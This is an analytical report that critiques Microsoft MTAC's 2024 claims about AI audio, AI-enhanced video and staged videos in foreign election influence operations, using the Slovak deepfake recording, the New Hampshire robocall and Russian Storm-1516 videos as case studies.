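# Microsoft's 2024 election reports on AI audio, small AI edits and AI-generated video

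## What Microsoft reported in 2024 and how it reached its conclusions

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort by a state, or people working for it, to shape opinion in another country. The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) tracks such operations. It has dozens of staff, according to *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries*, the written testimony to the US Senate of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2024). MTAC's general manager, Clint Watts, founded Miburo, a New York firm that researched foreign information operations and that Microsoft later acquired, according to ITPro's *Microsoft bolsters threat intelligence capabilities with Miburo acquisition*.

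MTAC published five reports on foreign efforts to influence the 2024 US presidential election. Microsoft released the first on 7 November 2023, when Smith and Hutson (2023) promised more in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections*. The others are dated 17 April, 9 August, 17 September and 23 October 2024. The reports deal mainly with Russia, China and Iran. In Microsoft's *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023), MTAC called Russia the most committed and capable of the three. Russia first worked to weaken American support for Ukraine and later attacked Kamala Harris's campaign. Chinese groups posed online as American voters to inflame divisive issues, and from July 2024 also attacked several Republicans in Congress who had criticised Beijing. Iran combined hacking with propaganda and aimed mostly at Donald Trump's campaign.

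A deepfake is audio, video or an image in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. In a fully synthetic video, AI has made all or nearly all of the picture and sound. AI-enhanced content is authentic or conventionally produced material with an AI-made part added, such as a cloned voice over real footage. Simple forgeries, such as a false story under a real newspaper's logo, need no AI, and neither do staged videos, in which people act out a false story for the camera.

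Nearly all of MTAC's figures measure a fake's success by its reach, meaning the number of views or shares. A view count does not show whether people believed the fake, because it rises equally whether a viewer is fooled, amused or writing a rebuttal. Even belief would not establish an effect on votes, since a person may believe a false story about a candidate and still vote as they had always planned.

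### The April report: a ranking and five factors

MTAC set out most of its thinking about AI in the second report, Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024). MTAC wrote that polished deepfake videos had not deceived voters on a large scale, which many people had feared after generative AI tools became widely available in late 2022. State-backed groups had rarely reached many people with AI content, and MTAC had seen it genuinely deceive an audience "in only a few cases".

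People mostly shared simple forgeries of a kind that propagandists had used for a decade. MTAC gave the example of fake news stories with a real outlet's logo, a regular Russian tactic. These stories drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic AI video MTAC had assessed.

The better-known claims about audio and small edits are secondary to this finding and compare AI fakes only with one another. MTAC said that fake audio did better than AI video, and that real material with a little AI mixed in did better than video made wholly by AI. It published no figures comparing either with simple forgeries, though it predicted that the simplest manipulations would probably have the most impact. Readers of the accompanying blog post, *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*, could easily miss this ranking, because the post names AI-enhanced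 and AI audio fakes as more likely to succeed in its opening paragraph and mentions simple forgeries only much further down.

MTAC then listed five factors that, in its view, govern how well AI content works.

MTAC reported that campaigns mixing real and AI-made material had convinced audiences better than fully AI-generated videos. Deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky had become routine by early 2024, but they failed to convince despite using quite sophisticated technology, and people often debunked them quickly. MTAC attributed this to all or nearly all of the video being fabricated. It described mixed campaigns that laid AI audio over authentic footage or placed a single AI-made item within a larger body of ordinary material. Both methods are also cheaper and simpler than making a full deepfake.

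MTAC used its firmest wording when it compared audio with video, writing that audio manipulations had "consistently been more impactful on audience perceptions". The voice recordings an AI system needs to imitate someone are easier to obtain than equivalent video, and they exist for more people. A believable voice also takes fewer resources and less computing power to produce. Finally, listeners have no picture in which to spot the visual oddities that give away a fake video. Only this last reason affects whether a listener will be fooled. The others explain why propagandists can make good voice fakes easily, which would make audio fakes more common but not individually more persuasive. MTAC gave one example, the fake recording of the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election.

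MTAC argued that fakes are more likely to deceive people in private than in public. On social media, many people see the same fake, and anyone who notices an oddity or recognises the old footage it came from can tell the rest. A person who hears a fake on a phone call or receives it in a direct message has nobody else there to question it. MTAC thought this explained a large part of audio's advantage. If so, the effect of the setting is hard to separate from the effect of the medium. A video sent to one person in a direct message might deceive just as well as a voice clip, and MTAC reported no comparison that kept the setting the same and changed only the medium.

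People are easier to deceive in a crisis, when they are frightened or when news is breaking and nobody yet knows what is true. MTAC pointed to the 2023 Maui wildfires, when accounts linked to the Chinese Communist Party posted AI-generated images as part of a disinformation campaign. MTAC did not report how many people the images deceived.

MTAC wrote that audiences "appear better" at judging familiar people than lesser-known ones. American voters have seen hundreds or even thousands of videos of a presidential candidate and will notice when something is off, but they are much less familiar with a local election worker. MTAC extended the point to languages and regions that an audience knows less well. It worded this factor more cautiously than the one on audio and named no case.

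Another problem with the settings factor is that Microsoft defined it in two different ways. In the report, a private setting is where the audience encounters the fake. In Microsoft's blog post of the same day, it is where the fake purports to come from, "such as a phone call", as opposed to a public setting such as a world leader's video address. Suppose someone fabricates a private phone call between two politicians and posts it on a public social network. By the blog post's definition the setting is private and the fake should do well, while by the report's definition it is public and the crowd should expose the fake. The explanation about crowds and isolated listeners supports only the report's version. The blog post's version needs a different explanation, perhaps that people expect a leaked call to sound rough and unguarded, but Microsoft did not offer one.

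### How the judgement shifted by October

By August MTAC had become more dismissive of AI content in general. It wrote in *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) that one Russian and one Chinese group had used generative AI "with limited to no impact", and that another Russian group, Storm-1679, had used it repeatedly against the Paris Olympics to little effect. Nearly all the groups MTAC followed had tried to use AI in their operations, but many had since gone back to methods that had worked before: simple digital manipulation, real material with a false description, and trusted logos on false information. The report makes no general claim about audio.

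Watts made the claim again in early September, at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington. "Audio is easier to create and more impactful as compared to the other mediums," Watts said, according to The Washington Times (2024), provided that it was well made and released at the right moment, in a time of crisis or conflict. Watts also repeated the April report's version of the point about private settings, saying that people tend to get duped when they are alone.

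Watts's account of small edits at the same event was less precise. Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail* quotes Watts as saying that "small fakes" tend to work better and cost less, since enhancing a video is much easier than generating a whole one. Watts added that all the Russian groups had tried deepfakes and then moved back to "bread and butter, small video manipulations". The article's example of a small fake was a real news agency's logo placed over a propaganda video, a simple forgery that needs no AI. So "small fakes work better" can mean that using a little AI works better than using a lot, or that using none works better than either. The April report supports the first reading with a general judgement and the second with a comparison of views and shares.

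The fourth report, Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), came out on 17 September. MTAC devoted much of it to staged videos and pro-Russian hacking groups and mentioned AI only in passing. The next day Smith told the Senate that Microsoft had not so far seen any impactful use of AI to influence or interfere in the US election.

A statement Microsoft published on 15 October is harder to reconcile with the claim about audio. *Escalating Cyber Threats Demand Stronger Global Defense and Cooperation* (2024) summarised the company's annual security report, which covered July 2023 to June 2024. Microsoft wrote that Chinese groups favoured AI-generated images while Russian groups used "audio-focused AI", and that it had not seen such content sway audiences. This is consistent with the April report if audio was merely the most effective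 of several kinds of AI content that had little effect. That reading fits MTAC's remark that AI content had seldom deceived anyone. It fits less well with the statement that audio had consistently affected what audiences perceived, because a consistent effect on perceptions is close to what most people would mean by swaying an audience.

In its last assessment before the election, published on 23 October in Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), MTAC wrote that traditional techniques had "much more impact and reach than AI-enhanced or AI-generated content". MTAC had ranked AI-enhanced content higher in April, but only in comparison with fully synthetic video. This time it compared AI-enhanced content with staged videos and spoofs. It based its conclusion on one staged video, which falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run and received millions of impressions, and an AI-voiced clip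 of Harris, which had received tens of thousands of views. MTAC also expected AI to make up only a "small subset" of the manipulated material that voters would see in the final days.

In the October report, MTAC restated one of the April factors more broadly, writing that manipulated images, audio and video often travel further and faster in times of crisis, whether or not they were made with AI. The August, September and October reports don't repeat the claim that AI audio has more impact than AI video. This is weak evidence that MTAC changed its mind, since these reports are mostly updates on particular groups and Watts was still making the claim in September. However, MTAC added no new audio case to support the claim in any of the three.

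Microsoft's blog post *As the US election nears, Russia, Iran and China step up influence* (2024) also qualifies the October conclusion. It reports that most of the recent Russian videos, a group that included both staged and AI-made ones, had received minimal engagement. So traditional methods produced many failures as well as the biggest successes that MTAC saw.

### What the judgements rest on

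MTAC wrote in April that it had created a process for assessing how foreign groups use AI. Its analysts worked with several other Microsoft teams, including the AI for Good Lab, to identify, sort and analyse incidents, and they logged cases of various types of manipulation. At the Billington summit, Watts said the log covered "hundreds of instances" over 14 months, which means it began around July 2023.

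Few outsiders could have assembled a collection this substantial, but the election reports include neither the log nor a summary of it. They do not break the cases down into audio, video, images and text, and they give no rule for scoring one case as more impactful than another. They also give no figures to support the phrase "several times more views and shares". A reader cannot tell how many recordings the claim about audio is based on.

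Watts told the Billington summit that the team logged every case it saw of a nation state using AI "in some form", Breaking Defense reported. The log therefore covers much more than deepfakes. For example, MTAC found that the operators of Iranian websites had probably used AI to reword articles stolen from American publications. The log excludes fakes by domestic campaigners, fraudsters and pranksters, unless MTAC tied them to a state.

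Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) describes how its team decides who is behind an operation. The team weighs technical evidence (such as who registered a website), behavioural evidence (how accounts post and share) and contextual evidence (who stands to gain), then states its confidence as low, moderate or high. Most attributions rest on public sources alone. The paper contains no corresponding procedure for measuring what an operation achieved.

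The team classes activity in closed or private groups as evidence that is not available from open sources. Microsoft does not own WhatsApp, Telegram or Facebook Messenger, so it has little chance to see fakes pass between their users. This skews the comparison between private and public fakes. Analysts can read the mocking replies when a deepfake of a president fails in public, but no one records the failure when a recipient deletes a voice clip from a private chat. The private fakes that analysts hear about are disproportionately those that alarmed somebody or spread widely, which alone could make private fakes look more effective than public ones. The bias can also run the other way, since a private fake that completely deceives its target may never be discovered.

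Detection may also be uneven between media. Smith told the Senate that the AI for Good Lab had built models to detect AI-made images and video, trained on about 200,000 examples, but he mentioned no such model for audio. MTAC's view of audio has some outside support. Shirin Anlen, who manages a rapid-response project that examines suspected deepfakes, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that AI audio fakes appeared to be both the easiest to make and the hardest to detect. Four of the six high-impact cases that the project had chosen to investigate in depth were audio, although six chosen cases cannot show how often audio fakes succeed.

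MTAC explained what it means by "impact" only after the election, in Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today's nation-state threats* (2025), which names three components. Scale is how many people see or click on the content. Stakes are high when the content concerns a sensitive topic, comes out at a sensitive time and reaches an audience that relies on it. Stickiness is how long the content lasts and how often people rework it or carry it to another platform. None of the three measures belief or votes, so a fake can have great impact by this definition without convincing anyone. It is unclear whether the analysts used the same definition in 2024. If they did, the October phrase "impact and reach" counts reach twice, because impact already includes scale.

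MTAC warned alongside its April findings that if a sophisticated deepfake were to influence the November election, the tool used to make it had probably not yet come onto the market, and that new tools were arriving nearly every day. Its assessment covered only what it had observed up to then. Microsoft has since stated on MTAC's web page that state-backed groups' use of AI in influence operations surged in the first half of 2025. Klepper (2025), in *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US*, reported that the company had identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries creating fake content with AI in July of that year. These findings cover how often states used AI and don't show how many people the fakes reached or convinced.

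## The fake Slovak recording of 2023 and other audio cases

MTAC named only one recording to support its claim about audio, a two-minute conversation in which the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová appear to plan how to rig an election. Šimečka led Progressive Slovakia, a liberal, pro-Western party, and Tódová investigates corruption for the newspaper Denník N. The conversation never took place. The recording began to circulate on 28 September 2023, two days before Slovaks voted.

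Microsoft placed the recording in the "Slovak presidential election cycle", and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, repeated the phrase, but the election was parliamentary. Slovakia elected a president in spring 2024, shortly before MTAC's report came out, which may explain the error. MTAC gave no view count for the recording and no evidence that listeners believed it. MTAC's only cited source is a WIRED news article, *Slovakia's Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023).

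That article explains the recording's success differently from MTAC. In a passage that Schneier reprinted in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*, WIRED said the fake was hard to rebut widely because Slovak law requires media and politicians to stay silent for 48 hours before a vote. It also pointed to a gap in the rules of Meta, Facebook's owner, which banned manipulated video of people speaking but not manipulated audio. The use of audio therefore mattered because of Meta's policy, but this doesn't settle whether people are more easily fooled by audio than by video.

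### How the recording spread

The Slovak journalist Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced the recording back to the messaging app Telegram. According to its metadata, the file was created shortly after 10 a.m. on 28 September. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his public channel from a private account called "Gabika Ha". Kőváry Sólymos traced it no further than that account. Harabin's post drew over 13,000 views and almost 500 shares. He later said he did not remember sharing it.

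The recording reached a larger audience at about three in the afternoon, when former member of parliament Peter Marček posted it on two personal Facebook accounts. Marček told followers that he had no doubt it was real, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023). His posts received about 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares.

Estimates of the recording's audience vary. Robert Barca, who checks facts on Slovak Facebook for the news agency AFP, told Kőváry Sólymos that the fake had more than 100,000 views and mentioned another 30,000 from a single Instagram post. In The Dial's version, Barca counted over 100,000 people on Facebook alone. Tomáš Kriššák, of the Slovak company Gerulata Technologies, spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of listeners in The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023), but the article does not explain how Kriššák arrived at that number.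 The recording also spread through chain emails and closed groups, where nobody could count how many people heard it. Daniel Milo, who then ran the interior ministry's centre against hybrid threats, called what his team had caught "just the tip of the iceberg".

The first denial came from Denník N, which called the recording a hoax at 15:58, less than an hour after Marček posted it, according to a timeline compiled by the German newspaper taz and the press-freedom organisation IPI. The police followed at 16:41 with a warning about manipulated recordings in general. AFP published its full analysis at 21:51, nearly ten hours after Harabin's post. Facebook labelled the fake as false the same day but left Marček's copy online until at least November. Bloomberg's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023) reported on the recording the day before the vote. Rebuttals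 still appeared during the silence period, though it evidently made them vaguer and fewer.

### Whether people believed it

MTAC offered the recording as an example of "more convincing audio content", which is surprising given Slovak accounts of how it sounded. Kőváry Sólymos wrote that the sound was poor and did not feel authentic at first hearing, which is why the clip had subtitles. It circulated as a video showing two still photographs while the voices played. Tódová's voice breaks off mid-sentence and pauses unnaturally before replying. She told taz that the fake was so stupid that she just laughed. The Adapt Institute, a Slovak think tank, said a casual listener could tell that this recording and a later one of Robert Fico were fake.

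AFP's team found several anomalies in the recording but noted that no tool could identify AI-made content with certainty, according to ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023). A listener who already suspected Šimečka could have blamed the rough sound on a hidden microphone.

Some people believed the recording, though the evidence is second-hand. Tódová told The Dial that friends had written to her about university-educated colleagues who thought it was real and shared it. She told The Times that her readers recognised it as a deepfake, while people who voted for Fico's party, Smer, or the far-right Republika thought it was genuine.

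A survey from the following month fits that pattern but is not conclusive. CEDMO (2023), a Central European research centre on disinformation, had Ipsos question 2,117 people in Slovakia between 13 and 25 October. Smer voters trusted false reports more often than the general population did, and also encountered and shared disinformation more often. Most respondents had not noticed the news items they were asked about. CEDMO's published summary does not mention the Šimečka recording, so it cannot show how many people heard or believed it.

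### Why the case cannot isolate the effect of audio

The clip combined several of MTAC's five factors. It was audio, it was AI-enhanced because it laid AI voices over authentic photographs, and it came out in the tense last days of a campaign. If it did deceive people, the photographs or the timing might have helped as much as the audio did.

MTAC attributes much of audio's advantage to people hearing fakes alone, but that explanation fits this case badly. The largest measured audience came from Marček's Facebook posts, which people saw in public. The conversation was private only in the sense used in Microsoft's blog post, which refers to the setting where a faked conversation supposedly took place. It was not obviously a phone call, though many reports called it one. In IPI's translated transcript, the fake Tódová worries that people around them might be listening, which suggests two people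 talking face to face in a busy place.

MTAC's point about familiar people also wrongly implies that Slovaks would have been comparatively good at spotting the fake, since Šimečka was a candidate for prime minister and Tódová was among the country's best-known journalists.

MTAC's list omits other likely causes. Two politicians with their own followings vouched for the recording or passed it on. The recording was about election fraud, which Smer and Republika had both raised in their campaigns. According to a CEDMO survey that Kőváry Sólymos cites, 54 per cent of voters already feared such fraud. On the same day, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of interfering to help Progressive Slovakia win. Milo saw similarities between the Russian statement and the recording but said he could not prove a connection.

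To tell whether the audio format helped the story spread, one would need to know how the same story would have done as a written post or a conventional video from the same accounts on the same afternoon. The closest comparison is the transcript sent with the chain emails, but nobody counted its readers. Another AI imitation of Šimečka's voice, which announced a plan to raise beer prices by 70 to 100 per cent, had appeared on 26 September, before the silence period began. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes that clip as widely shared but gives no figure to compare with the one for the later recording.

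The case also may not belong in a study of state-backed operations, because no public finding identifies the recording's maker. Milo worked from the hypothesis that Russia was responsible. His centre concluded that the recording was artificial and could significantly damage the election's credibility, which is a judgement about risk. Tódová told taz that a prosecutor declined to open a case in January 2024, having found no recognisable crime. Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023, later updated) reports that prosecutors then took the matter up and that Tódová testified on 6 March. Neither account reports a charge.

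### Whether it swung the election

Smer won with 22.9 per cent of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia came second with just under 18 per cent. Because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia several points ahead, commentators abroad asked whether a deepfake had decided the result. The Dial's subheading says that it had, although the article itself says nobody can measure the effect definitively.

The exit polls are weak evidence for the theory. Pollsters interview people who have already voted, so if the recording had turned voters against Šimečka or brought out more of Fico's supporters, the effect should have shown up in the exit polls as well as the count. The recording could explain a gap between the polls and the count only if it made Fico's voters less willing to talk to pollsters.

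De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that distrustful Fico supporters tended not to cooperate with pollsters regardless of the recording, so the polls probably understated his support. Tomáš Valášek, a vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, similarly told The Times that many of these voters expected a rigged election and thought the pollsters were involved. A recording about vote-rigging might have hardened that suspicion, but it cannot have created it in two days. Pre-election forecasts also did not consistently favour Šimečka. A Russian state television report from the eve of the vote, transcribed by IPI, cited predictions of 18 to 25 per cent for Smer and 15 to 20 per cent for Progressive Slovakia. Both parties' results fell within those ranges.

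De Nadal and Jančárik also describe voters as receptive to Fico's message for reasons that long predated the recording. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and over half believed disinformation about election manipulation. Almost four in five regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active since at least 2010, and 69 per cent of the population thought that Ukrainian refugees received preferential treatment. These figures do not prove that the recording had no effect, and De Nadal and Jančárik do not claim that they do. They warn that messaging apps hide much of a fake's circulation, and that politicians can make a deepfake more influential by presenting it as genuine.

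Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia in the official results. Each voter who switched from Progressive Slovakia to Smer would have moved the margin by two votes, so the recording would have had to convert about 74,000 people to account for all of it. That is more than half of the roughly 130,000 views that Barca's higher count implies, even if every view came from a different voter. Uncounted sharing could lower that proportion, but the recording would still have had to persuade people at a rate that nobody has documented. Valášek said his party's analysis suggested that it had done better than Smer among people who decided in the last days. The party has not published that analysis, though a losing party would have had good reason to blame the recording instead.

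A more plausible version is that the recording changed few minds but brought Šimečka's opponents out to vote. Veronika Hinčová Frankovská, of the Slovak fact-checking group Demagog SK, suggested this to The Times. Afifi, in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, goes further and asserts that such material played a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters, but also calls the analysis "speculative and hypothetical" because the necessary data were missing in early 2024. Mobilisation would have to be even more widespread than conversion to explain the whole margin, since each extra Smer voter adds only one vote to it. A smaller effect remains possible, but to detect it researchers would need to compare turnout among similar people who did and did not hear the recording.

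### The New Hampshire robocall and the Taiwanese endorsement

A case from the United States is much closer to the private setting MTAC had in mind. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received automated calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their votes for November. The state's attorney general put the number of calls at 5,000 to 25,000. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, later admitted to commissioning them and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. MTAC did not mention the calls in April, and they would not have qualified for its log of state-backed cases.

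Each person who answered the robocall heard the voice alone, but any one of thousands of recipients could report it. The attorney general's office announced an investigation the next day and said the voice appeared to be artificial. MTAC's reasoning about isolated listeners applies better to a call aimed at one person. Biden won the primary comfortably as a write-in candidate, whose supporters had to add his name to the ballot by hand. His win rules out a decisive effect, but it does not show how many people believed the call or stayed home because of it.

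The Taiwanese case is the only one of the three that Microsoft attributed to a state-linked group. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks*, published on 4 April 2024, describes audio clips that a group linked to the Chinese Communist Party posted on the day of Taiwan's presidential election that January. In the clips, a probably AI-generated voice imitated Terry Gou, the billionaire founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and endorsed one of the candidates. Gou had left the race in November and endorsed nobody. He denied that the audio was authentic, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections*. YouTube acted against the clips before they reached a significant number of users. Days earlier, Taiwanese fact-checkers had debunked a forged letter in which Gou appeared to endorse the same candidate, so anyone following the story had reason to doubt the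 clips.

Microsoft described the Gou clips under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)". Techdirt's *Microsoft warns that China wants to use AI to disrupt elections* (2024) argued that the failure in Taiwan should make people question how effective such campaigns are. Thirteen days after publishing its account of the clips, Microsoft released MTAC's statement that audio manipulations had "consistently" affected audiences more, without mentioning the clips alongside it. The clips show that an audio fake can fail for lack of an audience, even if audio is the stronger medium. They don't refute MTAC's statement, because too few people heard them to show whether the voice would have been convincing.

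All three fakes used AI audio, imitated well-known people and came out within two days of a vote, yet the Slovak recording reached far more people than the Taiwanese clips did, so the medium cannot explain the difference. Distribution is a likelier explanation. Harabin and Marček shared the Slovak recording with their existing followers and Facebook left Marček's copy up, whereas YouTube cut off the Gou clips early.

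## AI voices on video compared with staged videos

In mid-September 2024, Russian-language accounts on X and Telegram posted a video in which an AI-generated voice makes Kamala Harris appear to say that Donald Trump would not "even die with dignity", a crass reference to the attempts on his life. In Microsoft's October report, MTAC concluded that Russian influence actors had made the clip to stoke anger at Harris, but it did not name a group. Of the examples in the election reports, this clip comes closest to testing MTAC's April judgement that authentic video with a little AI audio is more convincing than video made entirely by AI.

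The video works as a test only if its footage was real, which it probably was. Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) called the video "AI-enhanced" and attributed only the sound to AI, but it did not identify the original footage. *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives some indirect support. It reports that Russian actors altered videos of Harris's speeches, as an example of using simpler methods or of using AI to enhance material rather than generate it. ODNI did not specify which videos it meant.

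If the footage was real, the clip was the kind of fake that MTAC had rated more highly. It received tens of thousands of views on X after a correspondent for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, posted it on 23 September, but MTAC wrote that it got little engagement. This could be because Americans knew Harris's voice well and the clip circulated in public, two other factors that MTAC had identified. The clip's poor performance does not contradict MTAC's April ranking, because MTAC reported no fully synthetic video of Harris from the same weeks that did better.

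### Staged videos that succeeded and failed

Storm-1516, a Russian group that specialises in staged videos, had released its hit-and-run video a few weeks earlier. In it, a woman claims that Harris hit her with a car in 2011 and left her paralysed. MTAC said that an actor played the woman, and ODNI also concluded that Russians had staged the scene. The video received millions of impressions. Microsoft's September report describes a second staged video from the same period, which received millions of views. It shows supposed Harris supporters attacking a woman, and people who shared it said she was a Trump rally attendee.

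The figures for the AI clip and the hit-and-run video are not strictly comparable, because MTAC counted views on X for the clip and impressions across social media for the video. An impression usually means only that a post appeared on somebody's screen. But the gap between tens of thousands and millions is probably too wide to be due to the different counting methods.

The park-ranger video fits less well with MTAC's conclusion that traditional techniques reach more people. In the video, which Storm-1516 released on 25 September, a man posing as a ranger claims that Harris killed an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. MTAC gave no view count, but the video is one of three recent ones in Microsoft's October blog post, most of which received minimal engagement. The others are the "die with dignity" clip and an accusation against Harris's running mate, Tim Walz. The Walz video had about 5 million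 views, so the ranger video was presumably one of the two that did poorly. A staged video could evidently fail about as badly as an AI-voiced one, even with the same source, format and target as the hit-and-run video and with promotion by RT staff, who had also promoted the AI clip.

Microsoft was also inconsistent about how the ranger video was made. Its blog post says that Russian actors "continue to create AI-enhanced deepfake videos" about Harris and gives the ranger interview as the second example. The full report, published the same day, calls the video a staged interview with an impersonator and treats it as typical of Storm-1516's older methods. Deep Media's *Deepfake Detection Report* (2024) found "strong evidence" of manipulation in the video, although Deep Media sells deepfake detection and so has an interest in finding deepfakes. Microsoft's two descriptions could both be right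 if the group filmed an actor and then altered the recording with AI, but MTAC did not say that this happened.

### How Storm-1516 spreads a video

According to Microsoft's April report, the group usually begins with a person on camera, typically a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist, and a video channel it has created for the purpose. The YouTube channel that carried the ranger interview had no other videos a month later.

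Websites that the group runs or works with then cover the claim as news. The sites appear unconnected to the video or to one another. Some operate from the Middle East and Africa, while others publish in English under names such as DC Weekly and the misspelt Miami Chronical. For the hit-and-run story, the group used a days-old site that posed as a local San Francisco news outlet.

Russian officials, expatriates and sympathisers pass the story on. In the ranger case, an RT correspondent repeated the claim on social media and linked to a website used in earlier Storm-1516 operations. The website also carried the story and linked back to the YouTube video. Days or weeks later, Americans begin to repost the claim, probably without knowing where it came from.

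Anyone who looks into the story will therefore find a witness, a news article and a journalist discussing both. These seem to confirm one another, but they all lead back to the same video. MTAC thought the group's strength was building up this superficial evidence, and described most of the videos as "clearly scripted and unconvincing". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that how a fake is made determines how far it spreads.

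Storm-1679, the Russian group that imitates news outlets and other organisations, is a useful comparison because it changed where it posted but kept its main technique. It had routinely uploaded its videos to Russian-language Telegram channels since the summer of 2023. In September 2024 it shifted to X, where MTAC found that its videos got more engagement. One of its early videos about Harris, which showed a fake billboard in New York, had more than 100,000 views on X within four hours of appearing on Telegram. But the group turned to the American election at the same time, so the change of subject may explain some of the increase in engagement.

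AI fakes have also reached millions when influential accounts shared them. Check Your Fact's *Video Of Kamala Harris Calling Trump ‘Hitler’ On Joe Rogan’s Podcast* (2024) examined a clip that had over four million views on X the day before the election. A detection tool found AI-generated audio and signs of face manipulation. Although the clip imitated one of the best-known people in the country in a public setting, its audience was similar in size to those of Storm-1516's biggest successes. Earlier in the campaign, a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Harris's voice gained wide attention when Elon Musk shared it, Government Technology reported. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that most people would not believe the voice was hers but that it still made the video more powerful.

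Distribution cannot be the whole explanation, since the ranger story had a purpose-built channel, friendly websites and help from RT but still did not spread. A fake's subject must matter too. Many people who would ignore a story about a rhinoceros might share one about a paralysed girl. According to Breaking Defense, Watts made a similar point at the Billington summit, saying that people come up with the narratives that stick and that he had never seen an AI produce one.

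### The accusation against Tim Walz

On 16 October 2024 an X account posted a four-minute video that falsely accuses Walz of sexual assault. In it, a man gives the name of a real former student of Mankato West High School in Minnesota, where Walz had taught, and says Walz assaulted him in 1997. The Washington Post (2024) found the former student in Hawaii. He looked and sounded nothing like the man in the video and said he had never met Walz.

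AFP's *Tim Walz targeted by unfounded sexual abuse claim* (2024) found that the video spread by a route much like the one MTAC describes. The account that posted it was created in October 2023 and had mostly shared pictures of dogs. The first website to promote the video was about two months old and illustrated its article with the real student's yearbook photograph. Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University, said the site resembled others that Storm-1516 had used and believed the video was part of the same campaign.

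The original post attracted little attention for several hours. Then an anonymous account associated with the QAnon conspiracy theory reposted the video with a "Breaking" caption, and its post received more than 5.4 million views in the next 22 hours. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that how a video is distributed matters more than how it is made, because the recording and the accusation were the same before and after the repost. MTAC's report obscures this by attributing nearly 5 million views in under 24 hours to "the initial video". The comparison still has a weakness, since the QAnon account chose this video from the many rumours then circulating about Walz, presumably because its operator expected followers to share it.

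The choice of victim may also have helped. Few Americans could have known what an obscure former student looked like, which fits MTAC's view that fakes of lesser-known people are harder to spot. The Post reported that the name and the checkable biographical details made the accusation credible to some viewers. Others looked up yearbooks and social media accounts and worked out that the man was an impostor. This fits MTAC's argument that crowds expose fakes in public settings, but the video still drew millions of views.

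MTAC attributed the video to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence. US intelligence agencies had already blamed Russia but had not named a particular group. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) said that Russian actors had manufactured and amplified false claims of illegal activity by the Democratic vice-presidential candidate during his earlier career. It also said that related media showed several signs of manipulation, but did not describe them.

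Outside experts disagreed about what those signs were. Lead Stories (2024), a fact-checking site, called the video AI-generated based on several detection tools. Matthew Stamm, an engineer at Drexel University, told AFP that he had found some evidence of a deepfake, but that it was not conclusive. For *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, Williams (2024) asked two experts, who gave opposite answers. Andrew Lensen, of Victoria University in Wellington, thought the video was probably a deepfake because the upper and lower teeth seemed to merge and the eyebrows moved out of step with the speech, though he warned that the low resolution made this uncertain. Farid's models found no evidence that AI had generated the face or altered the lips, and only minor evidence of AI in the audio. He thought it more likely that someone was impersonating the student. Siwei Lyu, of the University at Buffalo, also leaned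 towards a real person playing a part.

Oren Etzioni, whose non-profit TrueMedia makes a detection tool, gave The Post a third interpretation, that the pictures were probably real but somebody had altered the sound. If they used AI, the Walz video, one of the most widely seen Russian fakes of the campaign, was AI-enhanced and supports MTAC's April claim about small additions of AI. If Farid and Lyu are right, it was staged and supports the October claim about traditional techniques. MTAC said only that the video showed signs of manipulation and that researchers were uncertain about their type and degree. Microsoft's blog post, however, lists the video among its AI-enhanced deepfakes, which would mean that the most successful of the three fakes it discusses used AI.

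### The imitation of Tom Cruise

In the summer of 2023, Storm-1679 used an AI voice in a much more elaborate production, *Olympics Has Fallen*, a feature-length film that attacked the leadership of the International Olympic Committee and posed as a Netflix documentary. Microsoft's *Russian influence efforts converge on 2024 Paris Olympic Games* (2024) describes an AI-generated narration in a voice resembling Tom Cruise's, a copy of Netflix's opening sequence, computer-generated effects and invented five-star reviews from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the BBC. MTAC thought the film showed more skill than most influence campaigns.

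The group had also tricked American celebrities into recording short messages on Cameo, a site where customers pay for personalised videos, and edited these into anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Some of these videos advertised the film and included a code that led viewers to its Telegram channel, so the celebrities appeared to recommend the fake documentary.

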